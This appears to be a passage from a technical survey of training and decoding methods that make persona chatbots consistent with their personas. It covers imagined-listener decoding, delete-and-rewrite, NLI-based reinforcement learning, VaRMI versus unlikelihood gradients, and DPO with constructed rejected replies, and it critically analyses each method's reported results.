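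Even at moderate settings, the listener makes the chatbot slightly worse at predicting what people say. Blender's perplexity on real PersonaChat replies rose from 12.0 to 13.2, so it gave each recorded token about 9% less probability on average. Some increase is expected, since people often say things that reveal nothing about their persona. The chatbot can also mention its persona too readily. When a partner said they were a recovering alcoholic, the original TransferTransfo said it was sorry to hear that, then claimed to be a retired professional athlete. The modified version replied, "i work in a company and i'm a workaholic." That is a terrible answer, though it fits the persona, who had spent 15 years at one company.

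Shea and Yu criticise the method for slowing replies and for needing greedy decoding, which reduces variety and quality by always taking the most probable next token. The method does need more computation, because the chatbot has to calculate its probabilities once for each persona at every token. Three personas triple the work, although the calculations can run in parallel. The second criticism is weaker. Kim and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, but *S*₁ is an ordinary probability distribution, so a chatbot could also sample from it.

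### Deleting and rewriting words

*Generate, Delete and Rewrite* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2020) corrects individual words after the chatbot has drafted a reply. An NLI model checks the draft against the persona. If it does not find that the persona entails the draft, it masks the 10% of words that most influenced its decision, with a minimum of one. Another network then replaces the masked words, with access to the persona but not the partner's message.

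In one example, the persona's mother was a dentist and the partner wanted to become a physical therapist. The draft was "I wish I could be a nurse." The system masked "nurse" and produced "I want to be a dentist like my mom." The draft had not contradicted anything, so the method also pushes neutral replies towards the persona.

Raters found 49.2% of the final replies consistent with the persona, counting irrelevant replies as failures. The figure was 38.8% for a plain Transformer and 65.4% for real replies. Choosing the right words to delete mattered most. Rewriting without deletion scored 42.4%, and deleting words at random scored 40.0%, about the same as the first draft.

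Song and colleagues trained their own drafting and rewriting networks, so their system is new rather than an addition to an existing chatbot. But they trained both networks with the likelihood loss, and trained only the NLI model on contradictions. The system handles one message at a time, and Shea and Yu object that it can't maintain consistency over several turns.

### What the chatbot had already learned

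Of these methods, the imagined listener provides the most information about the cause of contradictions. With random comparison personas, every probability in its formula comes from the unmodified chatbot. If the chatbot ignored its persona, a given word would be equally likely under all three personas. The listener's guess would then stay at one third, and the word probabilities would not change. But Blender's Contradict@1 fell by almost 12 points, so likelihood training must have taught Blender something about which words go with which persona.

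The hair example shows how a chatbot can have this knowledge and still contradict itself. The blonde persona lowers the probability of "brown" from 60% to 40% and makes "blonde" four times as likely, but "brown" is still likelier because it is a common answer. Ordinary generation depends on the final probability, in which a word's general popularity can outweigh its fit with the persona. The listener compares the same word across personas, so popularity largely cancels out. This also qualifies Kim and colleagues' view that their chatbots behaved more like plain language models.

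The result is evidence against a strong version of the missing-penalty explanation, in which a chatbot can't become sensitive to contradictions without negative examples. It fits the gradient analysis better, since the indirect penalty can already teach a chatbot to link words with personas. The chatbot is therefore inconsistent partly because it makes too little use of what it has learned.

The missing penalty could explain why training had such a weak effect. An explicit penalty on "brown" for blonde personas might have made the effect strong enough to control ordinary replies. The listener acts partly like such a penalty when the chatbot replies, because it lowers the probability of words that fit another persona better. With random personas, Blender still ranked a contradiction first in 30.6% of cases, so the knowledge already in the chatbot was far from enough to prevent contradictions.

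That knowledge may also be shallow. A chatbot that only learned to copy words from its persona would give "blonde" a higher probability for a blonde persona, and the listener would amplify this. Copying would help less with "i do not like country", because the word "country" would lead the listener to favor the country fan even though the sentence contradicts that persona. The persona fragments that appear at high settings suggest that copying accounts for some of the effect.

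General-purpose models can also be better at recognising good replies than at writing them. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) compared the two abilities in 14 models using the same test items, such as questions with a false assumption that a good answer should reject. Many of the models did substantially better as judges. The tasks did not involve personas, so the evidence is only indirect, but it makes a gap between a model's knowledge and its replies more plausible.

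More direct evidence comes from Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Persona Following at Decoding Time via Dynamic Importance Estimation*. They compare a model's probability for each token with and without one part of the persona, and favour tokens that this part makes more likely. Their method estimates which parts matter most in the current situation and uses the top two, since using more takes longer and eventually makes the replies worse. They tested it on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, without fine-tuning either model, by having them play characters from Chinese novels and scripts. For Qwen, GPT-4o preferred the new replies in 48.7% of comparisons and replies from an ordinary persona prompt in 38.5%. For Llama, the figures were 39.1% and 31.3%. The gains are modest, and GPT-4o judged how well the replies portrayed the character instead of counting contradictions. Still, the results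 suggest that newer models also make less use of a persona than they could.

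## Reinforcement learning, from classifier rewards to labelled replies, 2019 to 2023

A chatbot with NLI re-ranking needs the NLI model every time it replies, because the chatbot learns nothing from the re-ranking. Reinforcement learning trains the chatbot, using the NLI model's labels as rewards. The first such systems for persona dialogue were on-policy, so other models scored each reply the chatbot wrote. In 2023, Shea and Yu instead used a fixed set of human replies that already had labels.

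### Rewarding consistency and naturalness

The earliest system came from Song, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference*, several of whom later built the delete-and-rewrite system. They first trained a chatbot on film subtitles and PersonaChat with the likelihood loss. An NLI model trained on Dialogue NLI then compared each reply the chatbot wrote with every persona sentence. The consistency reward was:

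$$R_{\text{NLI}} = \max_i E_i - \max_j C_j$$

*E_i* is the NLI model's confidence that the reply entails persona sentence *i*, and *C_j* is its confidence that the reply contradicts sentence *j*. A reply scores close to 1 if it clearly entails one sentence and contradicts none, close to −1 if it clearly contradicts one and entails none, and about 0 if it is neutral.

A second classifier estimated the probability that a person, not the chatbot, had written the reply. It kept training on the chatbot's newest replies, so the kinds of replies it scored as unnatural changed as the chatbot did. This naturalness score made up 40% of the total reward and the NLI score 60%.

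Both classifiers can score only a finished reply, but the chatbot chooses one token at a time. To estimate each token's reward, Song and colleagues had the chatbot complete the reply five times from that point and averaged the rewards. A reply of 12 tokens therefore needs 55 extra completions. Training on the rewards alone was unstable, so they also kept training on human replies with the likelihood loss.

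A third NLI model, which had played no part in the training, labelled the results:

| Training | Entailing replies | Contradictory replies | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 13.2% | 12.1% | 34.5 |
| With naturalness reward | 14.0% | 11.3% | 32.3 |
| With NLI reward | 17.1% | 7.2% | 41.3 |
| With both rewards | 19.1% | 5.6% | 29.9 |
| Human replies | 48.0% | 1.2% | – |

The NLI reward accounted for most of the drop in contradictions. Used alone, it also made the replies less varied and raised perplexity. Adding the naturalness reward fixed both problems and reduced contradictions further.

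The evidence depends heavily on the third NLI model, which was also trained on Dialogue NLI and could make the same mistakes as the other model. Song and colleagues also asked people to judge consistency, but they rated most of the sampled replies neutral, and the differences between chatbots were not statistically significant. The judges preferred the new chatbot's replies for overall quality.

### Rewards for talking about the persona

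Mesgar, Simpson and Gurevych (2020), in *Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts*, trained TransferTransfo in a similar way. Their consistency reward was an average over all persona sentences and counted contradictions twice as heavily as entailments. Three more rewards covered relevance to the partner's message, fluency and repetition.

The extra rewards were necessary. A chatbot trained on the consistency reward alone and given the persona "i like hunting" answered a question about how it was doing with the word "hunting" five times. An NLI model that compares a reply only with the persona has no basis for penalizing this.

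Seven people compared 100 replies from the chatbot trained with all four rewards to 100 from the original. They called 52.7% of the new chatbot's replies consistent, up from 43.7% for the original, and 14.0% contradictory, down from 17.7%. The new chatbot clearly talked about its persona more, but it is uncertain whether it contradicted itself less, because the drop in contradictions is small enough to be due to chance.

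A chatbot can contradict its persona less without expressing it more. In another of Mesgar and colleagues' experiments, the chatbot with the fewest contradictions was one they had trained only for fluency. It avoided contradictions by hardly ever saying anything about itself. When the chatbot's replies were paired with persona sentences, the NLI model labelled 0.2% of the pairs as contradictions and only 0.5% as entailments.

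*You Impress Me* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) based its reward on how well two speakers get to know each other. Two copies of a chatbot held short conversations, and only one was trained. Half of that copy's reward came from a separate model, the Receiver, which scored how well each line matched the speaker's persona. The copy also got partial credit for later lines, including its partner's, so a question such as "what are your hobbies?" could earn a reward through the answer. The other half of the reward was for fluency and for fitting the conversation.

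The Receiver resembles the imagined listener from Kim and colleagues, since it learned by telling a speaker's real persona from a random one. It picked the right persona out of 32 in 93.8% of cases, but it never trained on labelled contradictions. "I hate country music" is more closely related to a country fan's persona than to a random one, so a Receiver trained this way could well reward the contradiction.

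Human raters scored 200 replies from 1 to 4, where 4 meant the reply was also consistent with the persona. The new chatbot got the top score for 26.2% of its replies, compared with 4.3% for TransferTransfo. This is a large improvement in using the persona, but the scale had no score for contradictions. Liu and colleagues also reported that the two copies could fall into repeated cycles after several rounds of training, and that the chatbot sometimes asked redundant questions.

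Shea and Yu criticise such methods as resource-intensive, because the chatbot has to keep writing new replies during training and developers need accurate models to score fluency as well as consistency. The problem remained in later work such as *RPTCS* (Ahmad, Mishra and colleagues, 2023), which used four separate rewards to train a chatbot to steer conversations towards topics that suit its partner's persona.

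Reinforcement learning has another difficulty, which applies to text generation in general. Pang and He (2020) explain in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* that a model that has started to write gibberish may get no reward for anything it tries, which leaves it nothing to learn from. Developers usually start from a model trained with the likelihood loss and mix in more likelihood training, as Song and colleagues did. Pang and He argue that this keeps the model close to where it started, so the gains are often small.

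### Real replies with altered personas

Shea and Yu avoided generating replies during training by combining Dialogue NLI with PersonaChat:

1. They looked for Dialogue NLI pairs in which one sentence was a line from a PersonaChat training conversation and the other was a persona sentence.
2. They added that persona sentence to the speaker's persona.
3. They removed any of the speaker's other persona sentences whose triples shared an entity with the new one, so that the persona would not contradict itself.
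4. They gave the line a reward of +1 if the pair's label was entailment and −1 if it was contradiction, and dropped the neutral pairs.

After further filtering with an NLI classifier, about 42,000 replies remained.

For instance, they added "i was born in london" to the persona of someone who had written about growing up in a very small town. They left the conversation and the reply as people had typed them.

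This is a clever way to make negative examples because the reply always fits the conversation. A chatbot can't learn to reject it just for being off topic, and has to use the persona. Li and colleagues had instead placed sentences from Dialogue NLI after other people's conversations, so a contradictory line might also be a poor answer to the last message.

The rewards are less reliable than Shea and Yu suggest, because they contain the errors in Dialogue NLI's partly automatic labels. Shea and Yu describe the rewards as human-annotated ground truth, in contrast to a classifier's noisy scores, but even their London example is doubtful, because a person can be born in London and grow up in a small town.

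### Importance weights

The training rule comes from the policy gradient, a standard formula for increasing a model's average reward. With *R(y)* as the reward for the whole reply, it is:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[ R(y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid P, h, y_{<t}) \right]$$

*J* is the average reward, and training moves *θ* in the direction of the gradient. With a reward of +1, the expression in the brackets raises the reply's probability, as the likelihood loss does, and with a reward of −1 it lowers that probability.

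The formula averages over replies that the model would write, but the replies in the dataset came from people. Importance weights correct for this difference. If people write a certain reply 40% of the time and the model would write it 10% of the time, the reply is four times as common in the data as it would be in the model's output, so it gets a weight of 10/40, or 1/4.

The exact weight multiplies such ratios over all the tokens so far, so it is very unstable. If the model gives each of 12 tokens half the probability that people do, the weight after the last one is 1/4,096, and at twice the probability it is 4,096. A few replies could then determine most of the training. Shea and Yu therefore used only the current token's ratio, an approximation they took from Pang and He. It introduces some bias but makes the weights much steadier.

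They still needed to know how likely people were to write each token, which nobody can observe. They tried two assumptions:

- **GOLD**, the method from Pang and He, treats all the recorded replies as equally likely. The denominator is then the same everywhere and drops out, leaving the model's own probability, *p*, as the weight for both good and bad replies.
- **VaRMI**, their own method, uses *p* only for bad replies and gives good ones a weight of 1. The chatbot has already trained on human replies, so Shea and Yu assume that it gives good replies about the same probability as people do.

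Pang and He designed GOLD to learn from good examples only. Its weights make a model concentrate on text to which it already assigns high probability, so the model covers less of what people might write. When models wrote questions about a passage, GOLD raised a score for overlap with the human questions from 20.7 to 22.0, but it also raised perplexity on those human questions from 6.0 to 7.7.

This is a drawback for persona words to which the model gives a low probability. In Kim and colleagues' example, a chatbot with a blonde persona gave "blonde" a probability of about 0.2%. GOLD would weight this word at only 0.002, while VaRMI would weight it at 1, as ordinary likelihood training does. VaRMI's assumption is clearly wrong here, since people playing a blonde character would say "blonde" much more often than 0.2% of the time, but the error helps because the word gets more training than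 it would under GOLD.

Shea and Yu found that VaRMI halved the average variation of the weights relative to their mean, from 3.81 to 1.91. This follows almost directly from VaRMI's definition, since about half of the replies were good and their weights were fixed at 1. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method for large language models that also weights good and bad examples differently and can train on fixed data. Le Roux and colleagues found that using the bad examples properly, instead of discarding them, improved accuracy.

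### How VaRMI's penalty differs from unlikelihood

Shea and Yu argue that their method has an advantage over unlikelihood training because it uses information about whole replies, while unlikelihood training penalizes individual tokens. Comparing the gradients of the two methods shows how far this claim holds.

Suppose a token in a bad reply has probability *p*. VaRMI moves the model in this direction:

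$$-p\,\nabla \log p = -\nabla p$$

The two sides are equal because the derivative of log *p* is 1/*p* times the derivative of *p*. VaRMI therefore lowers the token's probability as if the loss were simply *p*. The unlikelihood loss is −log(1 − *p*), so it moves the model in this direction:

$$-\frac{1}{1-p}\,\nabla p = -\frac{p}{1-p}\,\nabla \log p$$

Both methods push log *p* down, VaRMI with a strength of *p* and unlikelihood with a strength of *p*/(1 − *p*). The change in the token's score, before the softmax, is smaller by a factor of 1 − *p* in both cases:

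| Probability of the bad token | VaRMI, strength | Unlikelihood, strength | VaRMI, change in score | Unlikelihood, change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0101 | −0.0099 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | −0.09 | −0.9 |

The VaRMI and unlikelihood penalties are almost the same for an unlikely token, but for a token with a probability of 0.9, the unlikelihood penalty is ten times as strong. VaRMI's penalty is a special case of the general unlikelihood loss. Li and colleagues' formula for that loss includes a factor, *β*, that scales the penalty on each token. Setting *β* to 1 − *p*, and treating it as a constant within each training step, gives exactly VaRMI's update.

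Li and colleagues' method and VaRMI don't differ in whether they work on whole replies or tokens. Li and colleagues also labelled whole replies as contradictory, and VaRMI also applies its reward of −1 to every token in the reply, including the harmless ones.

VaRMI does have an advantage, which comes from its weaker penalty on predictable words. In the earlier example of "My hair is brown", unlikelihood lowered the score of the harmless "is" by 0.90 and of "brown" by only 0.60. VaRMI would lower them by 0.09 and 0.24.

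The difference is larger when good and bad replies share a word. If "is" follows "My hair" equally often in both, the combined loss under VaRMI is:

$$-\log p + p$$

Between 0 and 1, this loss is lowest at *p* = 1, so training still favours the harmless word. With unlikelihood at equal weight, the loss was lowest at a probability of only 50%. GOLD's updates to the shared word would cancel out and leave its probability unchanged. This supports Shea and Yu's concern that unlikelihood can damage the text, but not their explanation of why.

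The weaker penalty also makes high-probability mistakes harder to correct. If the model gives a contradictory word a 99% probability, VaRMI lowers the word's score by only about 0.01 per step, while unlikelihood lowers it by 0.99. VaRMI would then have to rely mostly on good replies to correct the mistake.

Shea and Yu note in their appendix that they did not let the weights fall below a small minimum, because training would otherwise have been too slow. This changes the comparison with unlikelihood for unlikely words. The exact value is given only in their code, but Pang and He tried minimums of up to 0.2 for GOLD. With a minimum of 0.1, a bad token with a probability of 1% would get a penalty ten times as strong as unlikelihood's. The penalty would stay that strong as the token became less likely, while unlikelihood's would weaken.

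The contradicting words that Kim and colleagues measured had an average perplexity of 106.7, which corresponds to a probability below 1%. If BlenderBot 3 gives such words similar probabilities, the minimum weight, rather than the formula, mostly determines how strongly VaRMI trains against them.

Shea and Yu also object that unlikelihood training treats neutral replies as good. Their own training leaves these replies out, but unlikelihood training could just as easily do the same.

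### Results on BlenderBot 3

Shea and Yu applied both methods to the 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot already trained on PersonaChat. Its perplexity on that dataset was about 5.8, less than half that of the small Blender that Kim and colleagues tested, but Meta's human evaluators had rated it less consistent than the first BlenderBot. Shea and Yu switched off its error-prone memory and internet search so that its replies would depend only on the persona and the conversation. Training took about 36 hours per method on two graphics cards, including the tests after each pass through the data.

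They first tracked the loss on about 5,000 examples held out of training. At the start, good and bad replies had similar losses, so BlenderBot 3 was not very sensitive to contradictions. After four passes with VaRMI, the loss had fallen slightly on good replies and almost doubled on bad ones. Doubling the loss squares the perplexity, so bad replies that started at a perplexity of 5.8 would have ended at about 34.

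With GOLD, the loss rose on both good and bad replies, but more on the bad ones. Shea and Yu suspected that this might also discourage the chatbot from choosing good replies. The rise is less worrying than it looks, because Pang and He found that perplexity on human text rose even when GOLD trained only on good examples and the model's output improved.

Both methods also did much better on the Dialogue NLI ranking test:

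| Version of BlenderBot 3 | Real reply first | Entailing reply first | Random line first | Contradictory reply first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.6% | 29.5% | 13.3% | 30.6% |
| Online reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 30.4% | 10.9% | 31.2% |
| GOLD | 37.5% | 37.3% | 5.4% | 19.9% |
| VaRMI | 37.6% | 37.6% | 4.4% | 20.3% |

GOLD and VaRMI each reduced Contradict@1 by about a third, and the differences between them were not significant. When the original chatbot ranked either an entailing or a contradictory reply first, it chose the contradictory one 51% of the time. Both methods reduced this to 35%. For comparison, the imagined listener had lowered Contradict@1 to 19.6% for Blender, a much smaller model, without retraining it.

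The online method made no significant difference, but the comparison was not a fair test of it. Shea and Yu based the method on the work of Song and colleagues but left out the naturalness reward, saying that leaving it out gives the best consistency at the expense of quality. But Song and colleagues' chatbot contradicted its persona less often with the naturalness reward (5.6% of replies) than without it (7.2%). Shea and Yu also took their rewards from a classifier trained on MNLI, while Song and colleagues had used Dialogue NLI, whose sentences come from PersonaChat.

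The test also favours the offline methods. It measures the probabilities of replies that people wrote, and GOLD and VaRMI train on such replies. Online training changes the probabilities of the chatbot's own replies, so it could reduce contradictions in conversation without affecting this test much. The labels for offline training and for the test come from the same system of triples, so a chatbot could improve partly by learning which replies this system labels as contradictions, even though the test conversations were new.

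Shea and Yu did not test unlikelihood training, although it is the closest alternative to VaRMI and their paper criticises it. They also did not fine-tune BlenderBot 3 on the good replies alone. Every good reply in their data expresses a persona fact, and Cao and colleagues had shown that selecting such replies can help a chatbot use its persona. The results are good evidence that the whole training procedure reduces the preference for contradictions, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty.

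### Conversations with 90 people

Shea and Yu recruited 90 people, mostly college students, and assigned 30 to each chatbot. Each person chatted for at least seven turns and only then saw the chatbot's persona. They rated the quality of the conversation and how well the chatbot had represented its persona, both from 1 to 5.

| Chatbot | Quality | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 3.20 | 3.67 |
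| With GOLD | 2.77 | 4.30 |
| With VaRMI | 3.33 | 3.97 |

GOLD improved consistency the most but had the lowest quality. Several people complained that this chatbot ignored what they had just said and talked about its persona instead. In one conversation, it played a Catholic nurse who loved pizza, and when asked how often it went to confession, it answered, "Every time i eat pizza." Some people also found their conversations almost scripted.

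VaRMI produced a better balance but didn't remove the problem. One VaRMI chatbot had a persona that loved ice cream. When its partner asked it to forget about ice cream and suggest a colour to wear to a party, it replied, "What color is the ice cream?"

The training data probably contributed to this. Every reply with a positive reward expressed a persona fact, so neither method had examples of a good reply that left the persona out. Neutral replies could have provided them. Shea and Yu acknowledged that the best consistency score may depend on the conversation, and that fully expressing a persona within seven turns can be unnatural.

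The ratings are also weaker evidence for VaRMI than for GOLD. In the raw scores, only GOLD's gain in consistency was significant. VaRMI's gains became significant after a statistical correction for differences between raters. The correction barely changed the averages but reduced the standard deviations from about 1 to less than 0.3. Such a correction works best when the same person rates several chatbots, but here each person rated only one, so a low score could come from either a strict rater or a bad conversation. VaRMI may well have improved both quality and consistency, but 30 ratings per chatbot are too few to be confident about differences of 0.13 and 0.30.

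The consistency question also measured how well a chatbot represented its persona rather than how often it contradicted that persona, so a chatbot that kept reciting its persona would score well. In the ranking test, about a fifth of the retrained chatbots' first choices were still contradictory, though the true share may be closer to 14% after allowing for mistaken labels.

VaRMI's sample conversations also include a contradiction. The chatbot that loved ice cream also disliked exercise and told its partner, "No exercise for me." A few turns later, the partner explained that a "work out party" meant exercising together, and the chatbot replied, "I would love to do that."

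## Preference pairs as a penalty in large language models, 2024 to 2026

Shea and Yu trained on replies that each had their own reward. Developers of large language models more often train on preference pairs, which are two replies to the same context, one preferred and one rejected. The standard method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They designed it for general preferences, such as a preference for more helpful answers, and other researchers then used it to make chatbots keep to a persona.

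Large models can play a persona described in the prompt without any persona training, but how often they contradict it is less clear. In *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation*, Jun and Lee (2025) had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters write conversations between pairs of ConvAI2 personas. An NLI model classified 10.6% to 16.1% of cases as contradictions, apparently counting only lines that agreed with or contradicted a persona sentence. By that measure, the NLI classifier in *MoCoRP* finds contradictions in 11.6% of cases in ConvAI2's human conversations. The comparison is rough because the classifiers differ, but some of the models' apparent contradictions are probably classifier errors.

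### The DPO loss

Let *y*⁺ be the preferred reply and *y*⁻ the rejected one, with persona *P* and conversation *h*. The loss for one pair is:

$$L_{DPO}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid P, h)}{p_{ref}(y^+ \mid P, h)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid P, h)}{p_{ref}(y^- \mid P, h)}\right)$$

Here *p_θ* is the model in training, and *p_ref* is a frozen copy made before DPO began, usually after supervised fine-tuning. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely training has made a reply. The function *σ*(*u*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*u*) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A larger *β* keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

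The DPO loss comes from a reinforcement learning objective, which is to maximize the average reward *r* minus *β* times the KL divergence from the frozen copy. The model that maximizes this gives each reply *y* a probability proportional to *p_ref*(*y*) · *e*^(*r*(*y*)/*β*). Solving for the reward gives *β* log(*p*/*p_ref*) plus a term that is the same for every reply to that context. Rafailov and colleagues assumed that people prefer *y*⁺ to *y*⁻ with probability *σ*(*r*(*y*⁺) − *r*(*y*⁻)), a common model of choice. The shared term cancels in the subtraction, so DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor new replies during training.

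Each training step moves the model in this direction:

$$\beta\, w \left(\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^+ \mid P, h) - \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^- \mid P, h)\right)$$

The weight *w* starts at 1/2 and shrinks as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model's text degenerate.

### A blonde persona and two replies

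For example, a chatbot's persona might be "I am a blonde girl with short hair", and its partner asks what its hair looks like. The preferred reply is "My hair is blonde" and the rejected one is "My hair is brown". Training raises the log-probability of the first and lowers that of the second with equal strength. Both replies start with "My hair is", so the updates cancel exactly on those words. In contrast, unlikelihood training had lowered the score of the harmless "is" more than that of "brown".

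At the last word, the update raises the score of "blonde" and lowers the score of "brown" by the same amount, and it leaves all other scores unchanged. The table uses the earlier probabilities and a step large enough to change the two scores by 1:

| Colour | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blonde (preferred) | 5% | +1 | 19% |
| Brown (rejected) | 60% | −1 | 31% |
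| Black | 35% | 0 | 50% |

The likelihood loss alone had changed these probabilities to 18%, 47% and 35%. DPO lowers the probability of "brown" much further, but most of that probability moves to "black", so the chance of a contradictory colour is 81% instead of 82%. As with unlikelihood training, the model needs other pairs to learn that "black" is also wrong.

DPO's updates also shrink slowly. At *β* = 0.1, Rafailov and colleagues' default, *w* falls to 10% only when the odds of "blonde" over "brown" have grown by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Developers therefore tend to use small steps and only one or two passes through the data.

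### Making the rejected replies

For persona dialogue, researchers have to create the rejected replies themselves. In *Persona-Consistent Dialogue Generation via Pseudo Preference Tuning*, Takayama and colleagues (2025) gave their chatbot a persona from another conversation and paired its reply, as the rejected one, with the human reply, as the preferred one. Shea and Yu had also changed the persona but kept the human reply. Takayama and colleagues found that DPO on their pairs gave more consistent and natural replies than supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with entailment-based rewards.

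*Persona-Aware Alignment Framework for Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2025) describes a similar method, in which the chatbot writes the rejected reply without any persona. Both methods avoid labelling, but many of the rejected replies will be neutral. For instance, a reply about loving ice cream doesn't contradict a blonde persona. And because a person wrote the preferred reply and a model wrote the rejected one, the chatbot can reduce the loss partly by learning to sound more human.

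*Enhancing Persona Consistency for LLMs' Role-Playing using Persona-Aware Contrastive Learning* (Ji, Lian and colleagues, 2025) avoided this second problem by having the model write both replies. For the preferred reply, the model received a character profile, then asked and answered five questions about the character and conversation before replying. For the rejected reply, it did the same with an empty profile. The smaller models could not always follow this format, so the team first fine-tuned them on 1,000 examples from a GPT model. The team made new pairs after each pass of DPO.

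They tested the method on CharacterEval, a Chinese benchmark with 77 characters, where a trained model scores the replies. For Qwen-7B, the results were:

| Score (higher is better) | Prompt only | Supervised fine-tuning | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying free of contradictions | 3.229 | 3.236 | 3.224 |
| Showing knowledge of the character | 1.956 | 2.336 | 2.431 |
| Accuracy of that knowledge | 2.728 | 2.945 | 3.051 |
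| Portraying the character's behaviour | 2.605 | 2.225 | 2.144 |

Baichuan2-7B used its profile more and got more of it right, but its score for avoiding contradictions fell slightly, from 3.327 to 3.288. The score for CharacterGLM-6B, a weaker model, rose from 2.504 to 2.911. This pattern makes sense because the rejected replies ignored the profile but did not necessarily contradict anything.

The preference training helped somewhat. Qwen's average over all categories was 2.849 with an ordinary prompt, 2.863 with the self-questioning but no DPO, 2.890 with DPO but no self-questioning, and 2.941 with both. But Ji and colleagues also tried the self-questioning prompt on GPT-4 with no added training, and GPT-4's score for avoiding contradictions rose from 3.343 to 3.551. A strong model can evidently become more consistent just by reviewing its persona before it replies.

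### Eeyore's altered profiles

*Eeyore* (Liu, Brie and colleagues, 2025) used rejected replies that were closer to real contradictions. Eeyore is an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that plays a client with depression so that trainee counsellors can practise. Its profiles list facts such as age and job, and the severity of various symptoms. The researchers first fine-tuned it on 3,042 real conversations.

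GPT-4o then checked more than 4,000 of its replies. On average, a reply matched 96.0% of the profile's attributes, but only 31.7% of replies matched all of them. Two replies written from the same profile would therefore rarely differ enough to make a useful pair. The researchers instead changed 30% of the attributes, for instance making a severe symptom mild, and had the model write the rejected reply from the altered profile.

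They kept a pair only if it passed two tests:

- GPT-4o had to find that the preferred reply followed the original profile better than the rejected reply followed the altered one.
- Under the original profile, the preferred reply's average probability per token had to be less than twice that of the rejected reply.

The second test removes replies that the model would hardly ever write, since penalising them would achieve little. It is still fairly loose, because if both replies have 12 tokens, the rejected one can pass while being almost 4,096 times less likely overall than the chosen one. The first test is odd because it does not check whether the rejected reply conflicts with the original profile. A reply about an unchanged attribute could fit both profiles and still become a negative example.

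Of 4,778 pairs, 1,933 passed. After one round of DPO, ten mental health professionals chatted with the model and chose between two replies at each turn, which gave 250 more pairs for a second round.

Fifteen other experts then compared Eeyore with two systems based on GPT-4o. They rated Eeyore higher on average for following the profile and for all four measures of realism, though some differences were not statistically significant. Scores from an automatic interviewer were almost the same for all three systems. For symptom severity, for example, Eeyore scored 4.29 out of 5 and the other systems 4.22 and 4.28. Liu and colleagues did not test the parts of their training separately, so the real conversations may explain much of Eeyore's advantage.

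### A trained-in listener

When the same model writes both replies and only the persona differs, DPO has much in common with Kim and colleagues' imagined listener. Let *p*₁ be the probability of a reply with the real persona and *p*₀ its probability with the altered or empty one. If the frozen copy also wrote the replies, then with unlimited pairs the DPO loss is lowest when:

$$p_\theta(y) \propto p_1(y) \left(\frac{p_1(y)}{p_0(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

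Like the listener, the model therefore favours replies that its persona makes more likely, but it does so without the extra computation at every token. In the earlier listener example, the chatbot gave "blonde", "brown" and "long" probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40% with its own persona, and 5%, 60% and 35% with the other one. With *β* = 1, fully trained DPO would change the first set to 52.5%, 17.5% and 30%. With *β* = 0.1, it would give "blonde" nearly 100%, although "long" is also consistent. Stopping early prevents such an extreme result, but the formula shows how this training could make a chatbot talk about its persona at every opportunity.

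### Penalties on mistakes the model rarely makes

Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) show in *Rolling With Resistance* how much the choice of rejected reply can matter. They trained models to counsel clients who argue against changing a habit, such as heavy drinking. A counsellor can fail by giving in to the client or by confronting them. The researchers made DPO pairs that differed only in which failure they rejected, using failures from the model's own replies.

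Before training, Qwen3-8B gave in to the client in 8.5% of its replies and confronted them in 35%. Training against giving in had no significant effect. Training against confrontation made the model more respectful of the client's position but less persistent about the client's goal. A judge preferred its replies to the original model's in 61% of comparisons on respect and 40% on persistence. Penalising contradictions could have a similar side effect in persona chatbots. Contradictory replies are usually about the persona, so the penalty could also discourage the chatbot from talking about itself.

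Chen and colleagues also tried rejected replies that another model had written following a script. The model being trained learned to rank about 80% of the pairs correctly, but its own replies did not change, because it already avoided writing replies like the scripted ones. This could explain why *BoB*'s unlikelihood training greatly increased the perplexity of contradictions but improved generated replies much less.

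### When both replies become less likely

Hong and colleagues had found that likelihood training raised the probability of both preferred and rejected replies. DPO can lower both, because its loss depends only on how the two replies' probabilities change relative to each other. If the preferred reply becomes half as likely and the rejected reply a tenth as likely, the loss falls, and the lost probability goes to replies outside the pair. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the preferred reply's probability "likelihood displacement".

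Researchers showed that training a model to prefer one answer to another can make the preferred answer less likely, even with a single prompt and one-word answers. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but the drop was harmless because the probability shifted to variants such as "yes".

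The blonde example did not show this effect because it changed each word's score separately. A real network represents the context as one list of numbers and each word as another. It scores a word by multiplying each number in the word's list by the matching number in the context's list and adding the results. Words with related meanings have similar lists, so raising one word's score can raise a related word's score even more.

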